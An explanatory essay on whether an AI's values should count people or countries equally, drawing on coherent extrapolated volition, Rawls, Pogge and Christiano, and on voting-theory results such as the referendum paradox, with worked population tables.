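# Persons or nation-states as the units of equal inclusion in an AI's values

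## The question and the three ways of counting

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Most of it concerns how to give an AI any chosen goal and ensure that the AI keeps it. A smaller body of writing concerns which goal to choose. If engineers could one day build an AI far more capable than any person or institution, and could reliably give it any goal, they would have to decide what it should do and for whose benefit. A common answer is that it should serve everyone equally, but this doesn't specify whether to count people or countries. There are about 8.3 billion people and a little under two hundred countries. If countries are the unit, they could all count equally, or the more populous ones could count for more.

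An AI's *value target* is the set of values or goals that its builders design it to serve. The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose wishes the builders start from when working out the value target. A programmer who writes "maximise human happiness" into a machine has chosen a value target without an extrapolation base, because she consulted nobody. The extrapolation base matters only when the target is derived from somebody's wishes. The best-known proposal for deriving a target this way is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

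### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that an AI should do what humankind would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. The paper begins with a small example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*. A helper who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity.

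1. Model the mind of each living person, in as much detail as the later steps require.
2. Work out what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to think, a character closer to the one they wish they had, and more years of growing up in company with everybody else.
3. Compare the results and look for agreement, giving strong and settled wishes more force than faint or confused ones.
4. Act where the wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. Steering the world towards one particular future takes more agreement than preventing something does.
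5. If people so extrapolated would prefer a different procedure, replace this one with it.

Arbital's explanatory wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the fourth step with pizza. Nearly all humans, however far one extrapolates their volition, would presumably want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. So the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene in their choice of toppings.

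The third step means that equal weight is not the same as majority rule. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a muddled preference held by 60%. Weight is easier to understand as a budget. Arbital's version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which a delegate can spend most of its limited influence on the question that matters most to it. A small minority that cares intensely about animals could then protect them, provided the majority does not care much either way.

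Equal budgets still leave questions open, including what happens if the negotiators cannot agree. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of the baseline in Bostrom's original model, which gives every participant an equal random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good. The other 99% would give up almost anything to avoid a 1% chance of that hell, so the 1% would gain control of the whole future even though everyone has equal weight. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason to reject the baseline.

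### Why everyone alive?

Yudkowsky's first reason for including everyone is moral. He says the programmers should not be jerks, and that the people who happen to build the first such AI are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anybody else. He supports this with a test involving Dennis, a man who believes that fairness requires him to own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on what to do about Dennis, but Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's own name from the advice before he looks at it. This rules out "Give the world to me" and leaves only general policies.

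He then applies the test to a much less comfortable case, in which al-Qaeda programmers are cautious enough to fear their own errors. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but he would never take that advice. The best either side can get from the other is the inclusion of the whole world.

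A second reason is that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. Arbital gives an example in which Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes rather than Bob's, and needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They have no reason to back her unless her wishes happen to be closer to theirs than Bob's are, and at that point they may as well ask for their own wishes to be included. The argument works best before anyone knows what the procedure would produce. Similarly, two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on the experiment that will settle it, and will find it easier to agree before the result is in.

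The third reason relies on a concept from game theory, the *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It is an option that people converge on without negotiating, because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too. For example, two strangers who must meet in New York without having arranged a place or time do surprisingly well by going to Grand Central Station at noon. "Everyone alive" is supposed to stand out in the same way among the possible extrapolation bases. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for starting from a chosen subset of minds, but still gives the universal version full marks as a Schelling point.

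Arbital's exclusions make it clearer how much each reason contributes. It leaves out other mammals, the dead, and any intelligent aliens that may exist. One reply to people who want them included is that living humans can speak for them. If people would, on reflection, want to protect animals or consult the dead, their extrapolated wishes will bring that about. Another reply is that the excluded minds might want dreadful things. But Arbital acknowledges that the AI's builders could use both replies word for word to justify extrapolating only themselves. The difference between excluding these groups and excluding other living humans is political. Mammals are not sponsoring the project, permitting it, or getting angry about it, and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, cannot complain.

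Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot complain either, but Arbital includes them. It again gives the moral reason, that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. It adds that these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Arbital therefore draws the line around the living for reasons of both fairness and convenience, and relies on each where the other is not enough.

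*Aligned to whom?*, a more recent statement from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies more on convenience. It still recommends extrapolating the volition of all living humans, but as the "obvious default coordination point" and explicitly not as an ideal. It also treats the topic as a distraction for now. It argues that nobody can yet reliably give an AI a particular goal, and that debating who should benefit encourages governments to see superintelligence as a prize worth racing for. This is a fair warning about timing, but it doesn't make the choice easier for the people who may eventually have to make it.

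Countries have no standing in this scheme. Yudkowsky remarked in 2004 that the starting procedure would not mention whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. If a person cares about France, that counts as one of her wishes, and France gets no further weight. If enough people wanted nations to carry weight of their own, the fifth step would allow them to arrange it. This concession is real but limited, because whichever unit comes first has the advantage. Small states would need the agreement of a world made up mostly of other countries' citizens, while under a rule that began with states, the citizens of large countries would need the agreement of many small governments.

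### An objection from below the page

In an unsigned comment on the Arbital page, a reader doubts that there is anything special about counting only living persons. The commenter imagines five people with different preferences. Alice wants equal weight for each living person, and Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. The commenter thinks none of these options is so strong a Schelling point that nobody could argue for another.

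The commenter then turns to peace. If the purpose of including everyone is to stop people fighting, it would be natural to give each party enough influence that it has no incentive to defect. Equal weight per living person does nearly the reverse, because it takes influence away from "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", the people best placed to wreck the arrangement or build a rival AI. The commenter argues that a superintelligence making everybody rich would not solve this problem. It would satisfy people who want only a happy, normal life, but many people also have wishes about what happens in the world at large, and those wishes compete for resources no matter how many resources there are.

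This seems right about the second and third of Yudkowsky's reasons. Which default seems obvious depends on who is choosing. Diplomats who work in the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state casts one vote, would hardly see 8.3 billion separate shares as the obvious default. And a concern for peace, applied consistently, leads towards a power-weighted bargain, in which each party's share reflects what it could get or block without agreement. The moral reason holds up better because it never depended on who could make trouble, but the commenter has a point there too. Someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk could divide all resources equally among the living or leave them where they are, and people would justifiably object to either choice.

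A short reply, also unsigned, refers to two sections added to the page, though its writer doubts the reply will satisfy the commenter. One of the sections makes a concession to the powerful. It supposes that 90% of humanity, fully extrapolated, would happily allow the enslavement of artificial minds. To guard against this, the AI would first work out everyone's CEV with equal weights. It would then work out a second CEV from the project's contributors alone, weighted by contribution, which could approve or reject the first but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI would try again with a version of humanity's CEV that left out any parts that would override others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV rejected that as well, the AI would shut down. Each person would therefore have equal weight in the total, but the contributors could veto it. A government that controlled the chips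 or the laboratories could ask for a veto on the same grounds.

### Three rules

States are the obvious addition to the comment's list of rival units, since they have armies and sign treaties. That leaves three rules to compare. Let *N* be the number of people in the world, *S* the number of states, and *n* the number of people in a given state.

- **One-person-one-weight:** each person's weight is 1/*N*, with no state in between. A country's people together hold *n*/*N*.
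- **One-state-one-weight:** each state's weight is 1/*S*. Divided evenly among its people, that comes to 1/(*S* × *n*) each.
- **Population-scaled national weights:** each state enters as one unit with weight *n*/*N*, which it holds as a block.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives *N* as 8,300,678,395 on 1 July 2026, a projection from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Worldometer's *most populous countries* supplies the 2026 figures for the three large states below. The United Nations has 193 member states, so *S* is 193. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state and one of the smallest members, has roughly 10,000 people. The last column shows weight per head as a multiple of the equal share 1/*N*.

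| Country | Population | One-person-one-weight: country's total | One-state-one-weight: country's total | Population-scaled national weights: country's total | One-state-one-weight: weight per head (equal share = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476,625,576 | 17.79% | 0.52% | 17.79% | 0.029 |
| China | 1,412,914,089 | 17.02% | 0.52% | 17.02% | 0.030 |
| United States | 349,035,494 | 4.20% | 0.52% | 4.20% | 0.12 |
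| Tuvalu | about 10,000 | 0.00012% | 0.52% | 0.00012% | about 4,300 |

Under one-state-one-weight, a person in India has about 1/34 of an equal share and a person in Tuvalu has about 4,300 equal shares, a ratio close to 1 to 150,000. The ratio depends on the estimate of Tuvalu's population. It would be about 1 to 140,000 with 10,500 people and about 1 to 155,000 with 9,500. The combined weight of India, China and the United States falls from 39% of the total to about 1.6%. People in countries with populations above *N*/*S*, or about 43 million, have less weight when states are counted instead of persons, and people in smaller countries have more.

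Both state-based rules also need somebody to draw up the list of states, and small changes to the list matter. If the list included the Holy See, a United Nations observer rather than a member, the residents of Vatican City would replace Tuvaluans as the most heavily weighted people, at more than a million times the weight of an Indian. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, so on a list of members its more than 20 million people would have no weight at all. One-person-one-weight avoids these disputes because a person counts wherever she lives and whoever governs her.

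### Weight and voice

The table's columns for one-person-one-weight and population-scaled national weights are identical, with both giving India 17.79% and Tuvalu next to nothing. The two rules differ in who may end up using each total. *Weight* is how much a unit's values count. *Voice* is who supplies the values that count for that unit: its government, a sample of its people, or a model of each person.

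Suppose that 60% of Americans want an AI to permit some practice and 40% want it to forbid the practice, all equally strongly. Under one-person-one-weight, the American 4.20% divides into 2.52% for permission and 1.68% for prohibition, and the second group can combine with people in other countries who agree with it. If the United States instead gets its 4.20% as a block and its government decides how to use it, the full 4.20% goes to whichever view the government enters, even if that is the minority's. But if a representative sample of citizens decides, and the AI's designers let the block divide as the sample divides, the result is the same as under one-person-one-weight, apart from sampling error.

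One-state-one-weight also leaves open whether a state's share goes to its government or its people. The designers could give Tuvalu's 0.52% to its cabinet or spread it over 10,000 modelled Tuvaluans, each of whom would then count 4,300 times as much as they would if everyone in the world had equal weight. Changing the size of the shares could address the complaint that small states get too much weight, but not the complaint about voice, that an unelected ruler is using his country's share.

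Voice matters more for CEV than for an ordinary vote, for two reasons. First, in Yudkowsky's procedure, 10% of people with strong preferences may be able to cancel out 60% with weak ones. If that 10% is spread evenly across all countries and each government enters only its majority's view, the minority's view drops out of the total. Second, a state has no mind to extrapolate. "Knew more" and "thought longer" describe changes to a person, and Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each individual. To extrapolate India, the designers would have to choose which Indians to model: the cabinet, the civil service, a few thousand people drawn by lot, or all 1.48 billion. If they model everyone and keep each person's answer separate, India's block of *n*/*N* becomes *n* shares of 1/*N*, and population-scaled national weights become one-person-one-weight.

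## Moral arguments for counting persons and for counting states

Philosophers debated whether to count persons or states long before anyone proposed giving humanity's values to a machine. They wanted to know what countries owe one another, who should write the rules of world trade, and whether a world government would be a good idea. AI builders can borrow from that debate, but its participants had treaties and parliaments in mind, and some of their best arguments depend on features of those institutions.

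### Persons as the units of concern

Thomas Pogge summarizes the case for persons in *Cosmopolitanism*. He calls a moral standard cosmopolitan if it meets four conditions. First, only human beings matter ultimately, so a tribe, nation or state matters only through its members. Second, it makes no difference which person suffers a given fate. Third, the standard covers every human being. Fourth, it binds everyone, so a Peruvian must take account of Koreans as well as other Peruvians.

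Economists call a standard *anonymous* if its verdicts don't depend on who is who. If one person in Tuvalu and one in India swap places, its verdict stays the same. Giving each state equal weight fails this test, because the swap changes how much each person counts.

Charles Beitz had reached a similar position in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Nobody earns their birthplace or the oil underneath it, and Beitz argued that people who did not know which country they would belong to would not agree to let such luck decide how their lives went. He also criticized the old habit of treating states as large persons. A state doesn't have aims in the sense that a person does, and it doesn't suffer when others override it, so its claim to be left alone has to come from what it does for the people inside it.

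None of this requires a world government. Pogge distinguishes the standard used to judge institutions from the institutions themselves, and thinks that whether a world state or a system of sovereign states would serve people better is partly an empirical question. Mikalsen (2019) likewise finds that cosmopolitan morality need not conflict with a legal order of sovereign states. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992), Pogge favored spreading authority over several nested layers of territory.

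Pogge's standard also differs from an AI's value target in that it concerns how people fare, whereas CEV concerns what people would want, including what they would want for strangers. An AI could satisfy Pogge's four conditions by looking after everybody's health and freedom with equal care, without consulting anyone. Moving from equal concern to equal shares in the extrapolation base requires the further premise that nobody's judgement about how the world should go deserves more weight than anybody else's. Most people who accept equal concern would probably accept this too, but someone who wanted the wise to decide on everyone's behalf would not.

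Pogge calls the idea that each person owes every other person equal respect and concern a "non-starter", and applies the demand to social institutions instead. Uwe Steinhoff argues in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'* that this alternative fails for much the same reasons. His objection has less force against the builders of an AI that is supposed to serve everyone. Unlike a mother who feeds her own child first, the people who set such an AI's goals would be doing something very like running an institution on behalf of other families.

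### Rawls's society of peoples

Beitz and Pogge took most of their tools from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but Rawls refused to use them as they did. In his theory of a single society, imaginary representatives of individual citizens choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether the citizens they represent are rich or poor, devout or secular. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls repeated the thought experiment for the world, but with representatives of whole peoples.

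Pogge's *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* compares the two versions. The international representatives know whether their people is liberal or merely "decent", and Rawls runs the procedure once for each kind. They choose rules of conduct, such as keeping treaties and helping societies too poor to support a decent government. They protect only their people's interest in remaining an independent and well-ordered society. Rawls says in a footnote that the arrangement is fair to peoples and not to individual persons.

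A decent people, in Rawls's sense, is not aggressive, respects basic human rights and consults its members, though it may consult them through recognised groups and need not give everyone an equal vote. Rawls thought liberal peoples should accept such a society as an equal and not treat it as an immature liberal society. Costa (2005) points out in *Human rights and the global original position argument* that this is why Rawls avoids appealing to individuals as free and equal, although the idea was central to his theory of domestic justice. Following his own reading of Immanuel Kant, Rawls also expected a world government to become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war.

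An AI builder who followed Rawls would give peoples equal weight whatever their size. This resembles one-state-one-weight, except that Rawls's procedure gives no representative to "outlaw states", societies too burdened to govern themselves well, or "benevolent absolutisms". Their inhabitants would therefore lose their place in the extrapolation base because of their rulers' conduct or their country's misfortune, which is an odd penalty for the people who already suffer most from both.

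The critics' main reply is that counting peoples can hide the individuals within them. Pogge asks whether the Kurds, the Chechens, the Maori and the Sami count as peoples, given that such groups often straddle state borders or live inside larger nations, and whether one person can belong to several peoples. Rawls does not answer these questions. Pogge also notes that within a single society Rawls gives associations such as churches and clubs no independent weight, so they matter only as far as individuals choose them and identify with them. But in relations between societies, Rawls treats peoples as having interests that do not reduce to those of any individuals. Liberal and decent societies both claim to care about their individual members, so their representatives could at least have protected the individual interests that both kinds of society recognise.

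Andrew Kuper made a related objection in 2000, when he argued for a "law of persons" in place of Rawls's law of peoples. In his view, a delegate for a whole people has no mandate to protect the members who dissent from its dominant outlook. Beitz (2000) is more conciliatory. He treats Rawls's book as a powerful challenge because it tries to reach many of the policies cosmopolitans favor from more conservative premises, but he suspects that large differences remain over human rights and the distribution of wealth.

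Jeremy Williams raises a more practical problem in *War and Global Public Reason*. Rawls keeps his framework neutral on whether all persons have equal worth, out of respect for decent peoples who reject human equality. Williams argues that this neutrality makes it impossible to judge whether a war is proportionate, since nobody can weigh deaths against benefits without a view on how much each death matters. An AI's value target would have the same problem, because a system that allocates medicine or responds to disasters must constantly compare harms to different people, and it cannot do that while suspending judgement on whether they matter equally.

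Rawls's remaining worry is about toleration, and counting persons partly answers it. Giving each person's values equal weight does not require those values to be liberal. If most members of a religious society would, on reflection, want to keep its hierarchy, their wish to keep it counts. But equal weight is incompatible with the view that some members' wishes should not count. A society built on that view could fairly say that the procedure is biased against it, and the AI's builders would have to reply that the bias is intended.

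### States as a defence against empire

The best moral case for counting states begins with weak states. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. According to Koskenniemi and Kari's *Sovereign Equality* (2020), he reasoned that nations consist of naturally equal men and so resemble free persons themselves. Beitz rejected this analogy, and its logic is weak, because the equality of a country's members with one another doesn't make ten thousand of them equal to a billion people elsewhere.

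The historical argument is more persuasive. In the nineteenth century, many European lawyers defended colonial rule by saying that Europe was looking after colonised people. It was less usual to argue that those people counted for nothing. One of these lawyers, Joseph Hornung, criticised the Christian powers for pursuing their own interests in the East, but then recommended "intelligent and disinterested tutelage of the feeble". Equality between persons fared no better than equality between states. In 1919 Japan asked, unsuccessfully, for a clause in the League of Nations Covenant against racial discrimination towards foreign nationals. The Americans suggested wording based on "all men are created equal", and the British foreign secretary, Lord Balfour, allegedly replied that this was an eighteenth-century proposition which he did not believe.

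Formerly colonised countries later made sovereign equality one of their main demands. During the drafting of a United Nations declaration between 1963 and 1970, they tried to extend it beyond legal standing to economic independence, including control of their own natural resources. Koskenniemi and Kari write that these countries used the principle as a "fighting expression", but that little came of the attempt.

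Colonial officials claimed to know what the people they ruled would want if they understood more, and outsiders who applied Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be making the same kind of claim. The resemblance is only partial, because CEV counts everyone equally and tries to build on each person's own ideals. But if engineers in one or two countries design the method for working out what everyone else "really" wants, people elsewhere have reason to want an institution of their own that can refuse the result.

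It doesn't follow that the institution needs a large share of the weight. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, put the core of sovereign equality in each state's autonomy and its protection from intervention. Equal treatment in law and equal votes are separate from this core and much less secure. They also point out that the early jurists obtained this protection for small states by excluding every other kind of group, so stateless nations get no protection from it.

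### Christiano's association of states

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, uses the equal importance of persons to argue for states as the units. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), he rejects several kinds of majority rule. One vote per state, for example, gives people in small countries too much power. It also lets a majority of states impose laws that may not fit the courts, schools and welfare systems a society has spent generations building.

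Suppose China and Vietnam settled their treaties by a joint majority vote of all their citizens. Each citizen would have equal power, but Vietnam would lose control of its own institutions. If the two countries instead weighted the votes so that each people had half the total, citizens would no longer have equal power, Vietnam would gain little security, and China's institutions would also be at risk.

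Christiano therefore wants representative states to negotiate agreements rather than vote, with an international law normally binding only the states that consent to it. But where cooperation is morally necessary, as with climate change or severe poverty, he thinks other states may put pressure on a state that refuses in order to free-ride on their efforts. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016) he gives three reasons for building on states: states are the most effective means so far of making power answer to people, they run complicated systems of justice that would be easy to damage, and democratic states can speak for their members abroad. Letting groups of states try different approaches is also valuable because nobody yet knows how best to end poverty or slow warming.

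He also says that the bargaining should be fair, but even though he defends states, he hesitates over whether to count states or people. He writes that fairness implies equal bargaining power between states, or at least power in proportion to population and major stakes. These two standards differ greatly for countries with populations as unequal as India's and Tuvalu's.

*Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* (Álvarez 2016) summarises an earlier chapter in which Christiano argues that equal votes suit people who have roughly equal stakes in what a government does. Christiano argues that a global democracy would ignore differences in stakes and leave some groups in a permanent minority. Álvarez objects that national democracies are also biased. Their parliaments must ratify treaties and answer only to domestic voters, so they neglect foreigners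 without consequence.

The theory of *demoicracy*, from the Greek for "peoples", tries to keep both units. Kalypso Nicolaïdis, Francis Cheneval and Richard Bellamy developed versions of it for the European Union, which they think should be neither a single nation nor a mere alliance. Citizens count as individuals, and peoples also count as self-governing groups that have chosen to live under common rules. An AI could crudely combine the two by giving half the weight to persons and half to states. On the figures in the earlier table, a Tuvaluan would still have about 2,150 equal shares and an Indian about half of one. A double majority, which requires both enough people and enough states to agree, is closer to what these writers want. It protects peoples from one another without letting a few small ones decide for everyone.

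### What survives the move to an AI

A legislature makes decisions through officials, whom people must choose, watch and sometimes remove, and much of Christiano's case for states is that they make this possible. If an AI worked out each person's values directly, no official would need to represent them, so accountability would give no reason to pass each person's share through a government. Somebody would still have to check that the AI had modelled people correctly and was doing what its builders claimed. States may be the only bodies strong enough to do that, but it is a different job from holding votes in the count.

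The argument from local knowledge weakens in a similar way. Christiano thinks the main obstacles to a world federation are informational and transactional, because nobody could gather and use the information needed to join so many societies into one just system. A machine able to carry out CEV would remove much of this difficulty, and Christiano's own view would then lean towards persons. For a long time, though, AI builders will have something cruder, and may badly need Vietnamese institutions to find out what Vietnamese people value. That would be a reason to give those institutions a voice, but not to raise or lower Vietnam's weight.

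*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) rejects global democracy because people in different countries do not yet depend on one another enough to need a common legal order that substantially erodes state sovereignty. They would be much closer to that level of interdependence if their lives all depended on the same AI.

Permanent minorities are probably a greater danger here than in elections, because a group that loses when engineers fix a value target may have no second chance, whereas a party that loses an election can run again. Equal budgets of influence, like those in Bostrom's parliamentary model, help because the Vietnamese can spend most of theirs on how Vietnam is run. However, China has roughly fourteen people for each person in Vietnam. If the Chinese spent an average of 7% of their budgets on how Vietnam should be run, they would match the Vietnamese even if the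 Vietnamese spent their entire budgets on it.

Counting each state equally would give the two countries the same weight, but Vietnam would still hold only one share in 193. No plausible weight would protect a small country against all the others combined. A rule against interference could protect it, and a builder can add such a rule to any of the three ways of counting. CEV already includes a weak version of this rule in its preference for holding back where people's wishes diverge.

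### Can persons carry a group's values?

Some things people value exist only in groups. One person cannot sustain a language, a religious festival, or a system of communal grazing. If such things matter, counting only individuals might seem to leave them out.

Counting persons can usually take account of their attachments to nations and cultures. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive more than almost anything else, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would count that wish as hers, just as it would count a French person's attachment to France. Rawls treated associations within a society the same way.

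The result of counting persons depends heavily on what the AI's designers ask them. Imagine a small island where every parent would raise a child in English if the neighbours were doing so, because the child will need work. Every parent would also prefer a future in which all the island's children grew up with the local language. An AI that added up each family's separate choices would help the local language die out, while one that asked people to compare whole futures would find unanimous support for saving it. Giving the island's government its own weight might also produce this better answer, but asking the islanders to compare whole futures would do so while counting only persons.

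Cases are harder when a group good depends on people who don't want to supply it. A tradition may need young people to stay in the village when some of them would rather leave. Giving the group a single block of weight would hide these reluctant members, as it hid the American minority in the earlier example, while weighting each person separately would include both sides in the total. Anyone who takes individuals as the ultimate units of concern will prefer individual weights, which a defender of the tradition may reasonably fear.

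The deepest disagreement is about extrapolation, or what people would value if they knew more and thought longer. Suppose that every speaker of a language would, under those conditions, stop caring whether it survived. A cosmopolitan would then have no objection to its disappearing. Someone who thinks a people has interests of its own would say that something had gone wrong, and would want the group to keep some weight even if all its members changed their minds. Only this second view requires groups as basic units. Its defenders also have to explain who would be worse off if the language disappeared, which is difficult if nobody, on reflection, would miss it.

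### Benefit, magnanimity and continuity

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change whatever view of justice a person already holds, rather than defending a theory of justice. They arrive at three demands on how the gains from superintelligence are shared.

The argument for *universal benefit* is that everyone would share the risk of superintelligence. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the danger if somebody built one, so fairness entitles her to a share of the gains. The entitlement belongs to her personally, and a payment to her government satisfies it only if the benefit reaches her. However, being entitled to benefits does not give her any particular say over the AI's values.

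Bostrom and colleagues come closer to addressing influence when they discuss uncertainty. Nobody knows who will build the first such system, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than accept a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. That is a reason to spread power widely, at least enough for individuals to keep control over their own affairs.

*Epsilon-magnanimity* takes its name from the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If the world became extremely rich, a tiny fraction of its resources could satisfy many values that people now neglect because of the cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. They extend the idea to community goods, which removes much of the worry about small languages, because a language with ten thousand speakers would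 not need much weight if keeping it cost almost nothing and nobody objected. The approach does not work where people object, as they might to a religious hierarchy or a claim to territory.

One-person-one-weight only partly satisfies the demand for *continuity*. Continuity requires enough stability that people can make agreements and rely on them, and limits on two kinds of change. One is concentration, in which wealth and power gather in fewer hands. The other is permutation, in which a person's future position depends less on her present one. One-person-one-weight does very well on concentration, since no distribution is less concentrated than equal shares, but it does badly on permutation because it cuts the link between what people control now and how much their values will count.

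Bostrom and colleagues say that one may want continuity because of a belief in a social contract, or "simply because one expects to be among the losers". In a footnote they consider an extreme permutation in which everyone draws someone else's position from an urn. Disruption aside, the poor could expect to gain at the expense of incumbent elites. The demand for continuity does not only protect rulers, since Bostrom and colleagues also warn that automated policing could let a regime survive without public support and take more for itself. Even so, anyone who gives continuity much weight has a reason to move from equal shares towards the present distribution of power, in which a billionaire counts for more than a farmer and the United States for far more than its 4.2% of the world's population.

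## How the totals differ when values are added up by person or by country

Once engineers have decided whose values an AI should serve, they can add those values up in one stage, with each person's values going straight into a single total, or in two stages, with each country producing a report and the AI combining the reports. Two-stage counting can be just as faithful to individuals, depending on how much of what a country's people want is included in its report.

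### When the two methods agree

Suppose everyone wants either X or Y, and everyone cares equally. Let *x* be the number of people in a country who want X, with *n* and *N* again standing for the populations of the country and the world. In a one-stage count, the country's people add *x*/*N* to X's total. If the country instead enters as a block of *n*/*N*, and its report divides in the same proportions as its people, a fraction *x*/*n* of that weight goes to X:

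(*n*/*N*) × (*x*/*n*) = *x*/*N*

The country's population cancels out, so borders have no effect on the total. The same is true when some people care more than others, as long as the reports include how strong people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them.

This only works if the AI adds the reports together. If delegates negotiate instead, one delegate holding India's 17.79% can offer deals and make threats that 1.48 billion separate people could hardly coordinate. The two methods also give different results when each country settles on one position before it reports, as governments normally do when they decide whether to sign a treaty, however divided their citizens are.

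### Three countries and 200 people

Country A has 110 people, of whom 56 want X and 54 want Y. Country B has 60 people, with 10 for X and 50 for Y. Country C has 30 people, with 5 for X and 25 for Y. X therefore has 71 supporters out of 200.

| Rule | What each country reports | Calculation | X's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person-one-weight | Nothing (people count directly) | (56 + 10 + 5) / 200 | 35.5% |
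| Population-scaled national weights | Its people's proportions | (110 × 56/110 + 60 × 10/60 + 30 × 5/30) / 200 | 35.5% |
| One-state-one-weight | Its people's proportions | (56/110 + 10/60 + 5/30) / 3 | 28.1% |
| One-state-one-weight | Its majority's position | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 33.3% |
| Population-scaled national weights | Its majority's position | (110 + 0 + 0) / 200 | 55% |

Giving the states equal weight while keeping the proportions within each one lowers X's total by 7.4 percentage points, because most of X's supporters live in the largest country. Keeping the population weights but reporting only each state's majority raises it by 19.5 points, because the 54 people in A who want Y are then counted for X. In this example, reporting only majorities distorts the result much more than weighting the states equally does.

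When equal states report only their majorities, X gets 33.3%, which is close to the true figure of 35.5% only because two errors of about the same size happen to offset each other. A has 55% of the people but only a third of the weight, which lowers X's total, and A's report leaves out its supporters of Y, which raises it.

Majority reports also make the total very sensitive to a few people's views. If two people in A switched from X to Y, X's weight would fall from 35.5% to 34.5% in a count of persons, but from 55% to zero with population-scaled weights and majority reports.

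### The referendum paradox

If each country reports only its majority's view, and each report is weighted by the country's population, an AI that follows the larger total chooses X, although 64.5% of the people want Y. Voting theorists call this a *referendum paradox*. *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a conflict between what representatives of separate districts decide and what the voters would have decided in a referendum.

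The two totals can differ even when nobody misrepresents anything. In *Referendum Design*, Nurmi (1997) imagines 99 voters and nine members of parliament, each representing 11 voters. In six of the groups, five voters say yes and six say no. In the other three, all 11 say yes. "Yes" has 63 of the 99 voters, but six of the nine members can truthfully say that most of the voters they represent want them to vote no.

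If every country had one vote and the same population, a view could prevail with the support of just over half the people in just over half the countries, which is little more than a quarter of the world's people. If populations differed, even fewer people could be enough, because small countries could form the majority.

Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculated how often the candidate with fewer votes would win by chance. With three states of equal size and many voters who choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, the probability is 16.2%. It is 12.5% if every possible division of a state's vote is equally likely. For an evenly divided electorate, the probability approaches 20% as the number of states grows, and it falls when one candidate is well ahead. They also list real cases, including four American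 presidential elections up to 2000 and the British election of 1951, when Labour won more votes than the Conservatives but 26 fewer seats.

Majority reports from countries can make a divided world look unanimous. If 51% of the people in every country wanted X, every country would report X. This would do more harm if an AI's builders intended it to act only on broad agreement, as in CEV, than if they intended it to decide close questions by simple majority, because the AI would mistake a narrow majority for broad agreement.

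### Minorities spread over many countries

When each country reports only its majority view, how much weight a minority loses depends on where its members live. A view held by 17.79% of humanity keeps that share under population-scaled national weights if its holders are the population of India, but it gets no weight if they make up 17.79% of every country.

Deaf people, gay people and people who care intensely about animals are a minority nearly everywhere. A national minority may be the majority in another country, as ethnic Hungarians in Romania are in Hungary, but no country has a deaf majority. Once each country has settled on its majority's position, these groups have no delegate to bargain for them, so they cannot make up for their small numbers by caring more, as they could in Bostrom's parliamentary model.

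Giving every state equal weight treats scattered minorities better if each country's report preserves the proportions within its population. A minority that makes up a tenth of every country then makes up a tenth of the total, however the states are weighted. The weights matter to groups concentrated in large or small countries, but only the form of the reports affects groups spread evenly across all countries.

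### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, asked in 1946 how many votes each country should have if its delegate must cast them all the same way. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007), he had the United Nations General Assembly in mind and hoped it would become a kind of federal world government. The square-root rule went out of fashion with the Cold War, though Poland later pressed for it, unsuccessfully, in the European Union.

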